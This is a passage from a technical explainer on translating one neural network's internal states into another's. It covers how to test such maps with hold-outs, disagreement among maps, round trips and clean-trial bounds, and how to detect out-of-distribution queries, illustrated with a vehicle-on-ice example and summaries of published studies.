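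The perfect score for direct matching isn't very impressive, because a map that changes nothing already matches a layer to itself without error. Near-ties may explain some of the failures of task loss matching, since many distant layers reached high accuracy. Comparing different networks is a harder test. For the ResNets, the corresponding layer could be identified from the combined network's accuracy in 66.39% of cases with direct matching and 35.28% with task loss matching. For the transformers, the figures were 11.85% and 10.00%, both close to the 8.3% expected by chance.

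### States that the target network never produces

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that task loss matching was producing states unlike any the target network produces itself. To check, they trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the network's usual states from states produced by unrelated images, then applied the detectors to translated states. In most cases, a detector could separate the translated states from the network's own almost perfectly, even though the combined network classified the images very well. This sometimes happened even when the map connected a layer to itself.

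Direct matching, by contrast, gave high accuracy only when the translated states looked like the network's own. Its failures on the test images were therefore visible in the results, whereas task loss matching could hide a failure. Balogh and Jelasity tested only image classifiers and don't know how far the problem extends. Their test images also resembled the anchors. On ice, direct matching could still return "uneventful road", which is a normal state for B, so a detector that checks for foreign-looking states would miss the error.

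A foreign state isn't necessarily a problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, distinguish harmless departures from pernicious ones. They studied experiments in which researchers alter a network's state to learn what it represents, but the same reasoning applies to translated states. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the departure v satisfies Wv = 0, then

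W(h + v) = Wh

and the next layer receives exactly what it would have received without the departure. If B had a coordinate that no later part of its network used, an absurd value there would do no harm.

A pernicious departure activates parts of the network that are inactive in all its natural states. Grant and colleagues constructed a small example in which they moved a state from class B towards class A by adding the difference between the two class averages. The network then answered "A", as intended, but only because of a unit that no natural state of either class activates. When they added a second input, the altered state gave the expected answer at low values of that input, but between 0.75 and 1 it gave a third answer that no natural state would have produced. They call this a dormant change in behaviour. Similarly, a translated state might make agent B brake correctly in every test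 but incorrectly when it starts to rain.

Some evidence suggests that altered states unlike a network's natural ones predict failures on new data. Grant and colleagues trained a small network on artificial data and compared two ways of fitting a map that locates the variables it uses. One method used only behaviour. The other pulled each altered state towards the average of natural states with the same values of those variables. Both were over 99% accurate on data like the training data, but the second stayed closer to natural states and did better on classes left out of the fit. Across runs, the distance between altered and natural states explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes. Real networks may behave differently, and the researchers have no general way to tell whether a given departure from natural states is harmful.

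The two objectives can also be combined:

task loss + ε × (distance from natural states)

Grant and colleagues found that small values of ε reduced the departures in a seven-billion-parameter language model without reducing accuracy. The operator could try something similar for ice. The task term would use A's icy recordings with the label "brake", and the distance term would pull the translation towards states in which B already brakes hard, such as when a slow vehicle is ahead. B would still have no state that means "ice", and its steering might be wrong, but it would slow down in response to a state that its network already handles.

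## Estimating the error outside the anchors before use

After fitting a map, the operator needs to estimate its error on roads with no recordings from B to check it against. A careful evaluator starts with the tests that need only existing recordings and leaves those that need moving vehicles until last. We assume the map has already passed the permutation test, so its fit isn't luck.

### Holding out a whole block

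In a blocked hold-out, the evaluator fits the map without a whole region, such as every icy frame or every frame from one city, and then tests it on that region. Suppose the anchors are the 100 ordinary ones plus five icy ones at a grip of −3, and that B's grip again equals A's on ordinary roads but is twice A's on ice. The correct translation of −3 is then −6.

| Anchors removed | Fitted grip coefficient | Translation of −3 | Error |
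|---|---|---|---|
| a random fifth, including one icy anchor | 1.98 | −5.93 | 0.07 |
| all five icy anchors | 1.00 | −3 | 3 |

The typical error over the whole random fifth is about 0.1, so the blocked hold-out gives a figure 30 times as large. Both figures are correct, but they estimate different errors. The random hold-out estimates the error on more ice of the same kind, which the final map will handle well because its anchors include ice. The next unlisted hazard may well differ from the anchors as much as ice differs from ordinary roads, and the blocked hold-out estimates the error in that case.

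If B's grip had also equalled A's on ice, the map would have passed. That would show that the relation on ordinary roads still holds at a grip of −3, but not that it holds at −6 or on gravel.

Frames recorded close together have to be held out together. At ten frames a second, a random hold-out often tests the map on frames a tenth of a second away from an anchor, so the smallest sensible block is a whole skid. The evaluator also has to repeat every tuning step without the held-out block. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, at first let the test texts influence how they reduced the dimension of their vectors, which inflated accuracy by 0.007 to 0.019. That leak was small, but using the icy frames to choose a penalty could matter much more.

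### How large the gap has been

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of hold-out in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They predicted forest biomass in central Africa from satellite and environmental data, using about 60,000 one-kilometre squares. R² was 0.53 when they held out random tenths of the data, but 0.14 when they held out whole geographical clusters. The typical error on the held-out clusters was 26%, barely better than the 27.7% from always guessing the mean. Beyond 100 km from the nearest training square, R² was practically zero.

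A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the original model, which used satellite data. The original model had therefore mostly been inferring each square's biomass from the biomass of neighbouring squares. A common diagnostic, which looks for spatial patterns in the model's errors, did not reveal this problem.

Blocking can also change the kind of error. In *Drone-based geospatial prediction modeling identifies Fasciola hepatica infection risk*, the accuracy of a model of liver fluke in Peruvian sheep fell from 0.88 to 0.62 under spatial hold-out. The model correctly identified a smaller share of uninfected areas (0.61 instead of 0.89) but a larger share of infected ones (0.98 instead of 0.61). The operator should likewise count missed ice separately from needless braking.

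Sometimes the training and held-out scores barely differ. *Modelled climatic suitability contraction and high-altitude persistence* reports a ranking score of 0.963 on training data and 0.953 on held-out blocks for a model of where a Tibetan fungus grows. A small gap can mean that the relation extends to the new blocks, or that the blocks were too close to the training data to test whether it does. Ploton and colleagues suspected that even their own clusters were too small. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) notes that spatial cross-validation is still poorly defined, and calls for evaluations suited to the area where the model will be used to predict. For the operator, this means holding out blocks that are about as far from the remaining anchors as the expected queries are.

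The choice of held-out data can reverse the ranking of a neural network's layers. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, fitted linear maps from the language model GPT2-XL to brain recordings of people reading short passages. Early and late layers predicted the recordings best when they held out random sentences, but middle layers did best when they held out whole passages. Across layers, the two sets of scores had correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 in two experiments, so an engineer who chose a layer by holding out random sentences would tend to pick one that does badly on new passages.

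Under random hold-out, a set of features with no linguistic content even scored higher than GPT2-XL. These features encoded only which passage a sentence came from and which sentences were close together in it. Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025), in *LITcoder*, found the same inflation in recordings of people listening to stories. Holding out continuous blocks lowered the scores, and dropping the moments next to each boundary lowered them further. Some recent studies of such maps hold out blocks by default, including *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) and, for most of its data, *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026).

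Gabriel and colleagues rotated the state vectors of five language models into a shared space and tested how often a text's vector from one model was closest to the same text's vector from another. The vectors matched 91–93% of the time on randomly held-out texts, but only 29–36% of the time on computer code and non-English text, which they had left out of the fit, and 30% of the time on mathematical expressions. The mathematics test should have been easier because it had only ten candidates to choose from, compared with 32 in the random hold-out.

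However, commands and bare lists, which were also absent from the fit, reached 90%, though these figures are rough because there were ten texts of each type. Like the animals cut from the film in the brain study, these texts were apparently within the support. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the map works outside the support unless the held-out block lies outside it. The evaluator can check this by computing the leverage of the held-out states from the remaining anchors.

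### Disagreement among equally good maps

A blocked hold-out needs paired recordings from the block. If there are none, the evaluator can fit many maps that match the anchors about equally well, apply them all to A's states from the unpaired region, and measure how much their outputs differ. The maps can vary in random seed, choice of anchors, penalty or form.

Suppose the recording noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator fits ridge regressions with penalties of 0, 1 and 10 to the 100 ordinary anchors. The three resulting maps have mean squared errors of about 3.09, 3.07 and 3.07 on held-out ordinary anchors, nearly all of it from noise. As before, they turn a grip of −3 into −3, −1.5 and −0.27 on average. Whatever the true relation is, if two maps differ by D, at least one of them is wrong by at least D/2. The first and third maps differ by 2.73 here, so at least one of them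 is off by about 1.4 or more.

A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary held-out data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. In a second experiment, ten classifiers of eye disease gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four camera types in their training data, but on a fifth type, the reliability of the probabilities differed markedly between two classifiers that differed only in seed.

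Linear models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure by choosing different representatives from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants, much as a map might use "looks wet" instead of "low grip". The predictors did about equally well on British test data but varied widely on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between their scores on the two groups was only 0.135, so picking the map that does best on ordinary roads is a poor way to find the one that does best on ice.

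The evaluator should compare translations state by state. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, the 50 classifiers' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Yet pairs of classifiers disagreed on an average of 51% of the photographs, compared with 24.5% for ordinary photographs of the same classes.

Random variation may miss the most worrying alternative, so it's better to search for it. For linear maps, the search has an exact answer. If the evaluator lets the total squared miss on the anchors rise by τ² above the least-squares minimum, the most that any coordinate of the translation can change is

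τ × √leverage

With τ² = 1, the average squared miss per anchor rises by only 0.01. But the slippery road has a leverage of 9, so its translated grip can change by 3, which is enough to turn a grip of −3 into normal grip.

For classifiers, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, search by training a second classifier, the critic. It learns to agree with the first on ordinary data and to disagree as much as possible on unlabelled data from the new region. They then bound the error in the new region by

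ordinary error + (disagreement in the new region − disagreement on ordinary data) + an allowance for sample size

The bound assumes that the true labels don't differ from the first classifier by more than the critic does. It held in nearly all of Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments, but they stress that nobody can bound the error under such a shift without some assumption. They consider only linear critics, since a sufficiently flexible critic could disagree about everything. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that if the search for a critic finds too little disagreement, the bound looks tight but may be false.

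### When all the maps share a bias

Agreement is much weaker evidence than disagreement. Write each map's translation as

Tᵢ(a) = correct translation + s(a) + eᵢ(a)

where s is the error that all the maps share and eᵢ is the error peculiar to map i. The difference between two maps is eᵢ − eⱼ, so s cancels. The spread would be the same whether s was zero or enormous.

In the ridge example, suppose the evaluator always uses a penalty of 10 and varies only which 80 of the 100 anchors go into the fit. On the slippery road, nearly every fit returns almost normal grip, an error of almost 3, because they all use the same penalty. The translated grips differ by only about 0.1, so their spread greatly understates the error.

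Large shared errors are common. On ObjectNet, two of D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers agreed on 49% of the photographs, but each was right on only about 26%, so they must have given the same wrong answer on at least 23%. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes a more extreme case, in which independently trained networks all relied on a simple but noisy feature, ignored more predictive ones, and misclassified the same examples.

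Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope, because their errors are often correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two language models are both wrong, they usually choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, especially if both are accurate. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) calculates that combining COVID-19 forecasts would have brought a 97% improvement if the forecasts had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, compared with the actual improvement of 34%.

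*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that agreement can approach 100% while the majority answer is almost certainly wrong, but only if the errors concentrate on one wrong answer. For translation maps, an obvious candidate is "uneventful road", because penalties, minimum-size solutions and discarded directions all favour it. The evaluator should therefore include some maps without these biases, even if they fit the anchors slightly worse.

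### Round trips

A round trip translates A's state into B's terms and back, using a second map S, and checks that

S(T(a)) ≈ a

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017) used this condition, called cycle consistency, as a training objective for image translation. The condition is attractive as a test because checking it requires no recordings from B.

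Unfortunately, a map that reverses the sign of grip passes perfectly. Let both T and S send (speed, distance, grip) to (speed, distance, −grip). Then

(0, 0, −3) → (0, 0, 3) → (0, 0, −3)

The round trip has no error, but B receives "unusually good grip". Any invertible map paired with its inverse has zero round-trip error, however badly the map scrambles the meaning.

Requiring the translated states to have the same overall distribution as B's own doesn't solve the problem. *Risk Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with IPMs* (2018) shows that both checks still pass when the correct map is followed by any invertible rearrangement that leaves B's distribution unchanged. Reversing the sign of grip is such a rearrangement if grip is above normal as often as below, and by the same amounts. This also happens in trained networks. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (2020)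 trained a network to translate handwritten digits into the same kind of digits, where the natural solution is to change nothing, but the network learned to swap digits, for example 2 and 6.

Round trips detect lost information. If T sets grip to zero, no S can recover it, so (0, 0, −3) comes back as (0, 0, 0). The evaluator has to run the test on A's icy recordings, because on ordinary roads the loss is only about 0.5% of the variance. A round trip can also fail because of an error in S or because B has no counterpart for grip.

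### Behavioural checks

A behavioural check consists of giving B the translated state and observing what B does. People usually know that a vehicle should slow down on ice, even if nobody knows what B's state vector should be. The reversed map fails this check immediately because B doesn't slow down.

The check needs control trials on the same roads without ice, because a map that always sends "obstacle ahead" would pass every icy trial. Trials should also cover everything B does with the state, since a map that makes B brake correctly can still make it steer as if the road were dry. They should be run under varied conditions, such as rain and darkness.

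B should also receive the translation during testing exactly as it will in use. When Armstrong and colleagues blended translated vectors into a language model's own state on arithmetic questions, a weight of 0.25 on the translation was almost always the best of those they tried. With a weight of 0.8 or more, the translations corrected no answers. Results on one subject also didn't carry over to another. The model Phi-3-Mini had the highest peak correction rate of the four target models on questions about misconceptions, but the lowest on arithmetic.

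Average scores over mixed trials can also mislead here. For Gabriel and colleagues, a question's position in the shared space appeared to predict whether a model called Pythia would answer it correctly, but they could no longer detect the effect among factual questions alone. Pythia had answered 21 of 24 factual questions correctly and none of 24 arithmetic ones, so the position could predict its results just by distinguishing the two types of question. The same problem could arise with a vehicle that passes on wet roads and fails on icy ones, so the evaluator should score each hazard separately.

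### Bounds from clean trials

Suppose B passes 300 independent trials on icy roads without a failure. If its failure rate there is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. For small p, the number of clean trials needed is about 3/p. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, and a bound of one fatal crash per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without one.

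The trials must be independent. If the 300 trials are frames from ten skids, 30 from each, and all frames from a skid succeed or fail together, there are only ten independent trials and the bound is 26%. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula for correlated outcomes, in which an average correlation ρ between N trials multiplies the variance of the observed rate by 1 + (N − 1)ρ. Here ρ is 29/299, or about 0.1, and the factor is 30, so even a modest average correlation can make most of the trials redundant.

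The bound also applies only to the mix of situations that the trials came from. A failure rate of 1% on icy roads could mean that B fails every time on a kind of ice found on 1% of those roads. The trials provide no bound for diesel spills or gravel.

Repeated attempts weaken the bound too. A map with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials. If engineers test 20 such maps independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. If they repair a map after a failure, they need to test it on fresh trials, since the repair may have been adjusted to the old ones.

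| Test | Fault it catches | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random hold-out | poor fit within the region of the anchors | any error in directions the anchors don't cover |
| Blocked hold-out | a relation that fails to extend to the removed block | failures in regions unlike every block tested |
| Disagreement among maps | translations that the anchors leave undetermined | errors that all the maps share |
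| Round trip | information lost in translation | reversed or scrambled meanings |
| Behavioural check | wrong actions in the tasks and conditions tested | wrong states that happen to produce the right action |
| 300 clean independent trials | failure rates above about 1% in the region tested | rarer failures, and failures in other regions |

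## Detecting at use that a query lies outside the support

A map that has passed every test can still receive a query from an untested region. B has no recording of that moment to compare with the translation, so a detector has to work from A's state vector, the translated vector or the raw sensor data. Detectors that use different sources can disagree about whether the same query lies outside the support.

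### Checking the source state or the translated state

The same four maps, which differ only in how they treat grip, each translate A's slippery road, (0, 0, −3). The table gives the leverage of A's state and of each translated state over the 100 ordinary anchors, in which grip varied slightly. This assumes that B's ordinary states have the same spread as A's. The average ordinary state has a leverage of 0.03, and very few would exceed 0.2.

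| Vector that B receives | Meaning in B's terms | Leverage of A's state | Leverage of the translated state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −3) | slippery road | 9 | 9 |
| (0, 0, 0) | uneventful road | 9 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 3) | unusually good grip | 9 | 9 |
| (−3, 0, 0) | normal grip, low speed | 9 | 0.09 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.2, a check on the output flags the correct translation and passes two of the three wrong ones. The map that ignores grip is the worst case, because its output is an ordinary state. If T sends ice and dry road to the same vector, no detector can tell them apart from that vector alone.

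A check on the source state raises an alarm in all four rows, including the first, where nothing is wrong. The alarm means the anchors provide little evidence about this query, but the translation may still be right. For instance, in the brain study, maps kept working for animals that the researchers had cut from the film.

Output checks are still useful because they catch faults that leave the source state normal, such as a damaged transmission or a map that nobody refitted after B's network was updated. They also catch the foreign states that Balogh and Jelasity found after task loss matching, although these states don't always make the target agent act wrongly. It makes sense to run both checks but rely mainly on the source check for ice.

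### How researchers score a detector

The usual score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Draw one unfamiliar and one familiar input at random and compare their alarm scores. Then

AUROC = P(unfamiliar scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than familiar ones.

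The AUROC involves no threshold, so it doesn't directly give the share of dangerous queries a detector would catch. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 means catching 57% of unfamiliar inputs at a false alarm rate of 5%. Catching 95% at that rate requires an AUROC of 0.99.

### Distance from the anchors

Leverage has a close relative called the Mahalanobis distance:

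D² = (z − μ)′ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the query's state vector, μ is the average anchor and Σ is the anchors' covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. For 100 anchors that average zero, D² is 100 times the leverage. The slippery road therefore has a D of 30, so its grip is 30 standard deviations from normal.

If the operator increases the number of ordinary anchors to 10,000, the slippery road's leverage falls to 0.09, low enough to pass a threshold of 0.2, while D stays at 30. The extra anchors reduce the noise in the fitted map but provide almost no evidence about whether the relation is still linear at −3, so D is the safer check.

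Both measures become less sensitive as state vectors get longer. With 1,000 coordinates, an ordinary state has a D² of about 1,000, give or take 45. A hazard that moves the state by five standard deviations in one direction adds about 25, which would be obvious with three coordinates but is within the ordinary variation with 1,000.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured this effect on image networks. When they kept only the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they had to look at the unfamiliar images to choose the directions, and the best directions for one set made detection worse on others. An operator could choose directions using the hazard list, but this would help only with listed hazards.

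Measuring distance from a single centre can also miss queries outside the support. If half the anchors come from slow city streets and half from motorways, a speed midway between them has almost no leverage, though no anchor is near it. This is harmless if the relation is linear. Li and colleagues describe the usual remedy for classifiers, measuring the distance to the nearest class average instead. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, discuss a related pattern in which familiar images commonly produce state vectors farther from the origin than unfamiliar ones do. A detector that treats a short vector as safe could then accept the inputs that a network barely responds to.

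If grip was exactly normal at every anchor, Σ has no inverse. Software that substitutes a pseudo-inverse then gives the slippery road a leverage of 0. The remedy is to measure the part of the query outside the anchors' span:

r = ‖z − Pz‖

where P projects a vector onto the directions that the anchors span. In this case P keeps speed and distance and removes grip, so r is 3 for the slippery road and 0 for every anchor.

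When vectors are long and anchors are few, r is large for every new state. If states spread evenly over 8,192 directions and the operator has 200 anchors, about 98% of a new state's squared length lies outside the span, whether the road is icy or dry. Real states are less evenly spread, but the threshold for r should still be based on ordinary states left out of the fit.

The third distance is to the nearest anchor, or to the k-th nearest if single anchors may be unreliable. The slippery road is at least 2.7 from any ordinary anchor, while most ordinary roads are well within 1 of one. This method needs no centre and no assumption about shape, but it depends on the units of each coordinate, as farthest-point selection of anchors does.

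Unusual anchors can also make this test less effective. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) set a threshold on the distance to the 50th nearest neighbour so that 99% of the training images would pass. In a collection of rock photographs, a few outliers, including a marble countertop, raised the threshold so much that the detector worked badly. Lowering the threshold so that only 98% passed cut the error rate from 52.5% to 27.9%.

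### Energy scores before and after translation

A different kind of check uses the numbers from which a network picks its answer. A classifier computes one number per possible answer, called a logit, and the energy score combines them:

E = −log Σ exp(logit)

Suppose B's logits for "continue", "slow down" and "stop" are 5, 1 and 0 on an uneventful road, which gives an energy of about −5.0. If all three logits were 1, the energy would be about −2.1, and this higher value would suggest an unfamiliar state. The map that ignores grip gives B the same uneventful road, so the energy stays at −5.0.

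Energy and similar scores measure how uncertain a network is about its answer, not whether the input is familiar. Li and colleagues tested 14 image networks with thresholds that let 95% of familiar images pass. On average, over 60% of unfamiliar images also passed. The scores also made familiar photographs of several objects look unfamiliar, because more than one answer was correct. Similarly, a vehicle's network could produce uncertain outputs at every ordinary junction but quite confident ones on ice, even if ice was absent from its training data.

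Gorbett and Jana tested how translation affects this check, using five models that turn texts into vectors. For each of seven datasets, they trained a classifier on the target model's vectors and used the same training texts to fit an affine map from the source model's vectors to the target's. They measured how well the classifier's energy distinguished that dataset's texts from another dataset's, first with the target's own vectors and then with translated ones. The table shows four of their 35 comparisons.

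| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Target and source | Accuracy before and after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| questions (TREC) | news | Cohere, Gemini | 97.0%, 91.2% | 0.921 | 0.766 |
| questions (TREC) | news | OpenAI, Qwen | 96.0%, 95.6% | 0.738 | 0.916 |
| encyclopedia entries | Yahoo questions | Gemini, OpenAI | 98.9%, 98.6% | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| sentence pairs (MNLI) | film reviews | Gemini, OpenAI | 62.4%, 61.3% | 0.367 | 0.092 |

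Under the bell-curve assumption, the fall in the first row means the check would catch 27% of unfamiliar texts instead of 64%, at a 5% false alarm rate. In the last row, the check was already worse than chance before translation. After translation, it rated a film review as more familiar than a familiar text about 91% of the time. The classifier's accuracy hardly changed, so testing accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

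Across the 35 comparisons, the AUROC fell in 19, rose in 15 and stayed the same in one. The average change was only −0.014, but 12 of the changes were larger than 0.1, five of them increases. Gorbett and Jana conclude that mapping largely preserves the classifier's confidence structure. That is fair on average, but an operator with only one pair of agents can't rely on the average change.

The increases are somewhat doubtful. The figure before translation uses only the target's own vectors, so the choice of source shouldn't affect it. Yet for OpenAI's model on the TREC questions, it is 0.738 in the comparison with Qwen and 0.954 in the comparison with Cohere. That difference is larger than the apparent gain from 0.738 to 0.916. Also, when Qwen is the source, OpenAI's and Mistral's models have identical figures before translation in six of the seven datasets. Some of the rows may therefore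 be mislabelled.

The design tests whether an output check still works after translation, but it doesn't include a check on the source vectors or measure whether the map translated the unfamiliar texts wrongly. Both models could also read those texts well, so none of them was like ice for B. The practical lesson is only that an operator shouldn't take an energy threshold that works on B's own states and apply it to translated ones.

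### Disagreement while the system is running

After testing, the operator can keep comparing equally good maps by running several of them on each query and raising an alarm when their outputs differ. This takes some extra computation, which is small for matrices and larger for neural networks.

Biases that all the maps share don't show up in the spread of their outputs, and more data can shrink the spread without reducing the bias. Suppose B's true grip is g + g³/9, where g is A's grip, so that −3 should become −6. Linear maps fitted to different samples of ordinary anchors return about −3. With recording noise σ, their outputs vary by about 3σ if each sample has 100 anchors, by 0.3σ with 10,000 and by 0.03σ with a million, while the error stays at about 3.

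Li and colleagues found this pattern in a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. They kept a range of plausible final layers instead of a single one, and used the uncertainty among them to detect images of anything else. Detection got worse as they added training images of the three classes, because the plausible layers became more alike.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Each of these scores needs a threshold. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, provides one without assuming bell curves. The operator sets aside n familiar states, computes their scores, and gives a new query with score s the value

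p = (1 + number of set-aside scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

The test raises an alarm if p is at most 0.05. With 99 set-aside states, a slippery road that scores higher than all of them has a p of 0.01, so it raises the alarm.

The guarantee assumes that the set-aside states and the new query are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to have come in any order. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank, so at most 5% of familiar queries cause an alarm. Randomly selected frames from last summer aren't exchangeable with a frame from this November, so false alarms may become much more common as the leaves fall.

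Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only false alarms. The share of icy roads the detector catches depends entirely on the score. If the score is the energy of a translated state that represents an uneventful road, p will look ordinary even when the road is icy.

Conformal prediction can also put a margin around the translation itself, but assuming exchangeability is more dangerous here. The operator records the errors on the set-aside anchors and finds a margin that covers 95% of them. For the map that always sets grip to zero, this margin is about 0.2, because ordinary grip is seldom further than that from zero. On the slippery road, B would receive "grip 0 ± 0.2, with 95% confidence" when the true value is −3. The 95% doesn't apply to this query because it comes from outside the support and so isn't exchangeable with the anchors.

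### When the encoder hides the difference

All the checks on state vectors assume that A's encoder gives a new situation a new vector. If f_A(ice) equals f_A(dry road), both have the same leverage, distance, energy and disagreement. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the two overlapped heavily in its state space. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

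Larger networks have fewer such overlaps but still have some. To find the best that any score could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on familiar and unfamiliar states together, although a real detector can't train on both. Even with state vectors from the largest model they tried, the classifier's AUROC was more than five points below perfect on a difficult set of new image classes.

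Yang and colleagues argue that narrow training data make the problem worse. If all the training images are microscope slides of colon tissue, "this is a slide" is true of every image, so it doesn't help distinguish the classes. They prove that a network keeping only the information needed for its task would discard that feature. They didn't measure the lost information directly, and real networks compress less than the theorem assumes, but the detection results fit their account. The table gives AUROCs averaged over ten narrow datasets, with a separate image classifier trained on each.

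| Check | Images of a different kind | New classes of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| energy | 0.876 | 0.780 |
| nearest neighbours | 0.911 | 0.761 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.944 | 0.784 |
| nearest neighbours in a general-purpose encoder | 0.996 | 0.651 |
| general-purpose filter, then nearest neighbours | 0.992 | 0.758 |

The general-purpose encoder, DINOv2, had learned from a wide range of images and was not trained further on the narrow dataset. Using it as a first filter almost solved the problem of detecting foreign images, but did not help detect new classes of the same kind, such as a type of land use missing from a satellite dataset. For a delivery vehicle, ice is probably closer to a new class than to a foreign image, since an icy road still looks like a road.

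General-purpose encoders also miss some kinds of unfamiliar input. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhuyan, 2026) compared three such encoders, using CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar images. For each encoder, a generative network estimated how probable a state vector was among familiar ones, and a low probability was taken as a sign that the input was unfamiliar.

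| Encoder | Street numbers | New object classes | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| DINOv2 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

DINOv2's training makes its features insensitive to corruption, which helps with recognising a blurred dog but makes it harder to detect that the camera is blurred. Bhuyan converts each score into a p-value and bases the decision on the smallest one. The combined detector had an AUROC of at least 0.94 on all three sets and on a fourth set of textures.

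Taking the smallest p-value raises the false alarm rate. If three independent checks each raise a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one does so 14% of the time. To get back to 5%, each check needs a threshold of about 1.7%, which makes it less sensitive. Bhuyan proves that the combination catches at least as much as its best member when both use the same threshold, so the proof doesn't account for this adjustment. In the experiments, the gain from covering blind spots was clearly larger than the loss of sensitivity.

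Bhuyan also describes a simple way to find blind spots in advance, which is to blur the familiar images, add noise to them, and measure how much each score changes. This test ranked the study's six detectors (two per encoder) in the same order as their success on corrupted photographs. The operator could run the same test on A's ordinary recordings. A second encoder also needs input that reveals the hazard. Black ice can be almost invisible to a camera, so a road temperature sensor may help more than another image network.

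### When detection can be learned at all

Theorists have also studied whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 conference paper with largely negative results. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, no algorithm works in general, because the right decision about a state in the overlap depends on how often unfamiliar situations produce it, and familiar data contain no information about that.

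Fang and colleagues prove that, for ordinary fully connected networks, assuming only that queries inside and outside the support don't overlap makes detection learnable only if the number of possible states is finite. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result and then looked for ways around it. They showed that separation can be insufficient even with no limit on how many familiar samples the algorithm may collect, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many borders between familiar and unfamiliar.

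The answer changes if every unfamiliar state is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept a query if it lies within τ of some familiar sample and raise an alarm otherwise. It never accepts an unfamiliar state, and its false alarms become rarer as the samples fill the familiar region. This is the nearest-anchor check with τ as the threshold. If the size of the familiar region has a known limit, so does the number of samples needed. Garov and Chaudhuri get similar results without such a gap if the probability density of familiar or unfamiliar states can't change abruptly.

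These conditions are of limited help for the vehicles. Grip varies continuously from dry asphalt to black ice, so no gap separates familiar states from unfamiliar ones. The number of samples needed can also be too large to collect. If the familiar region is ten times as wide as τ, filling it takes roughly 1,000 samples with three coordinates and 10¹⁰⁰ with a hundred, unless the states occupy only a small part of that space. The theorems also address only whether a state is familiar, while the operator mainly wants to know whether the state's translation is wrong.

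### Most alarms about rare dangers are false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of dangerous queries, raises a false alarm on 5% of the others, and one query in 10,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 queries, it raises on average 0.95 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so only one alarm in 527 is real. If B receives ten translations a second, the detector raises a false alarm every two seconds on average.

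The operator can raise the threshold, but the detector then misses more queries that lie outside the support. The table shows the same detector under the bell-curve assumption, with an AUROC of 0.99.

| False alarm rate | Dangerous queries caught | False alarms per 10,000 queries | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 500 | 1 in 527 |
| 1% | 83% | 100 | 1 in 121 |
| 0.1% | 58% | 10 | 1 in 18 |
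| 0.01% | 33% | 1 | 1 in 4 |

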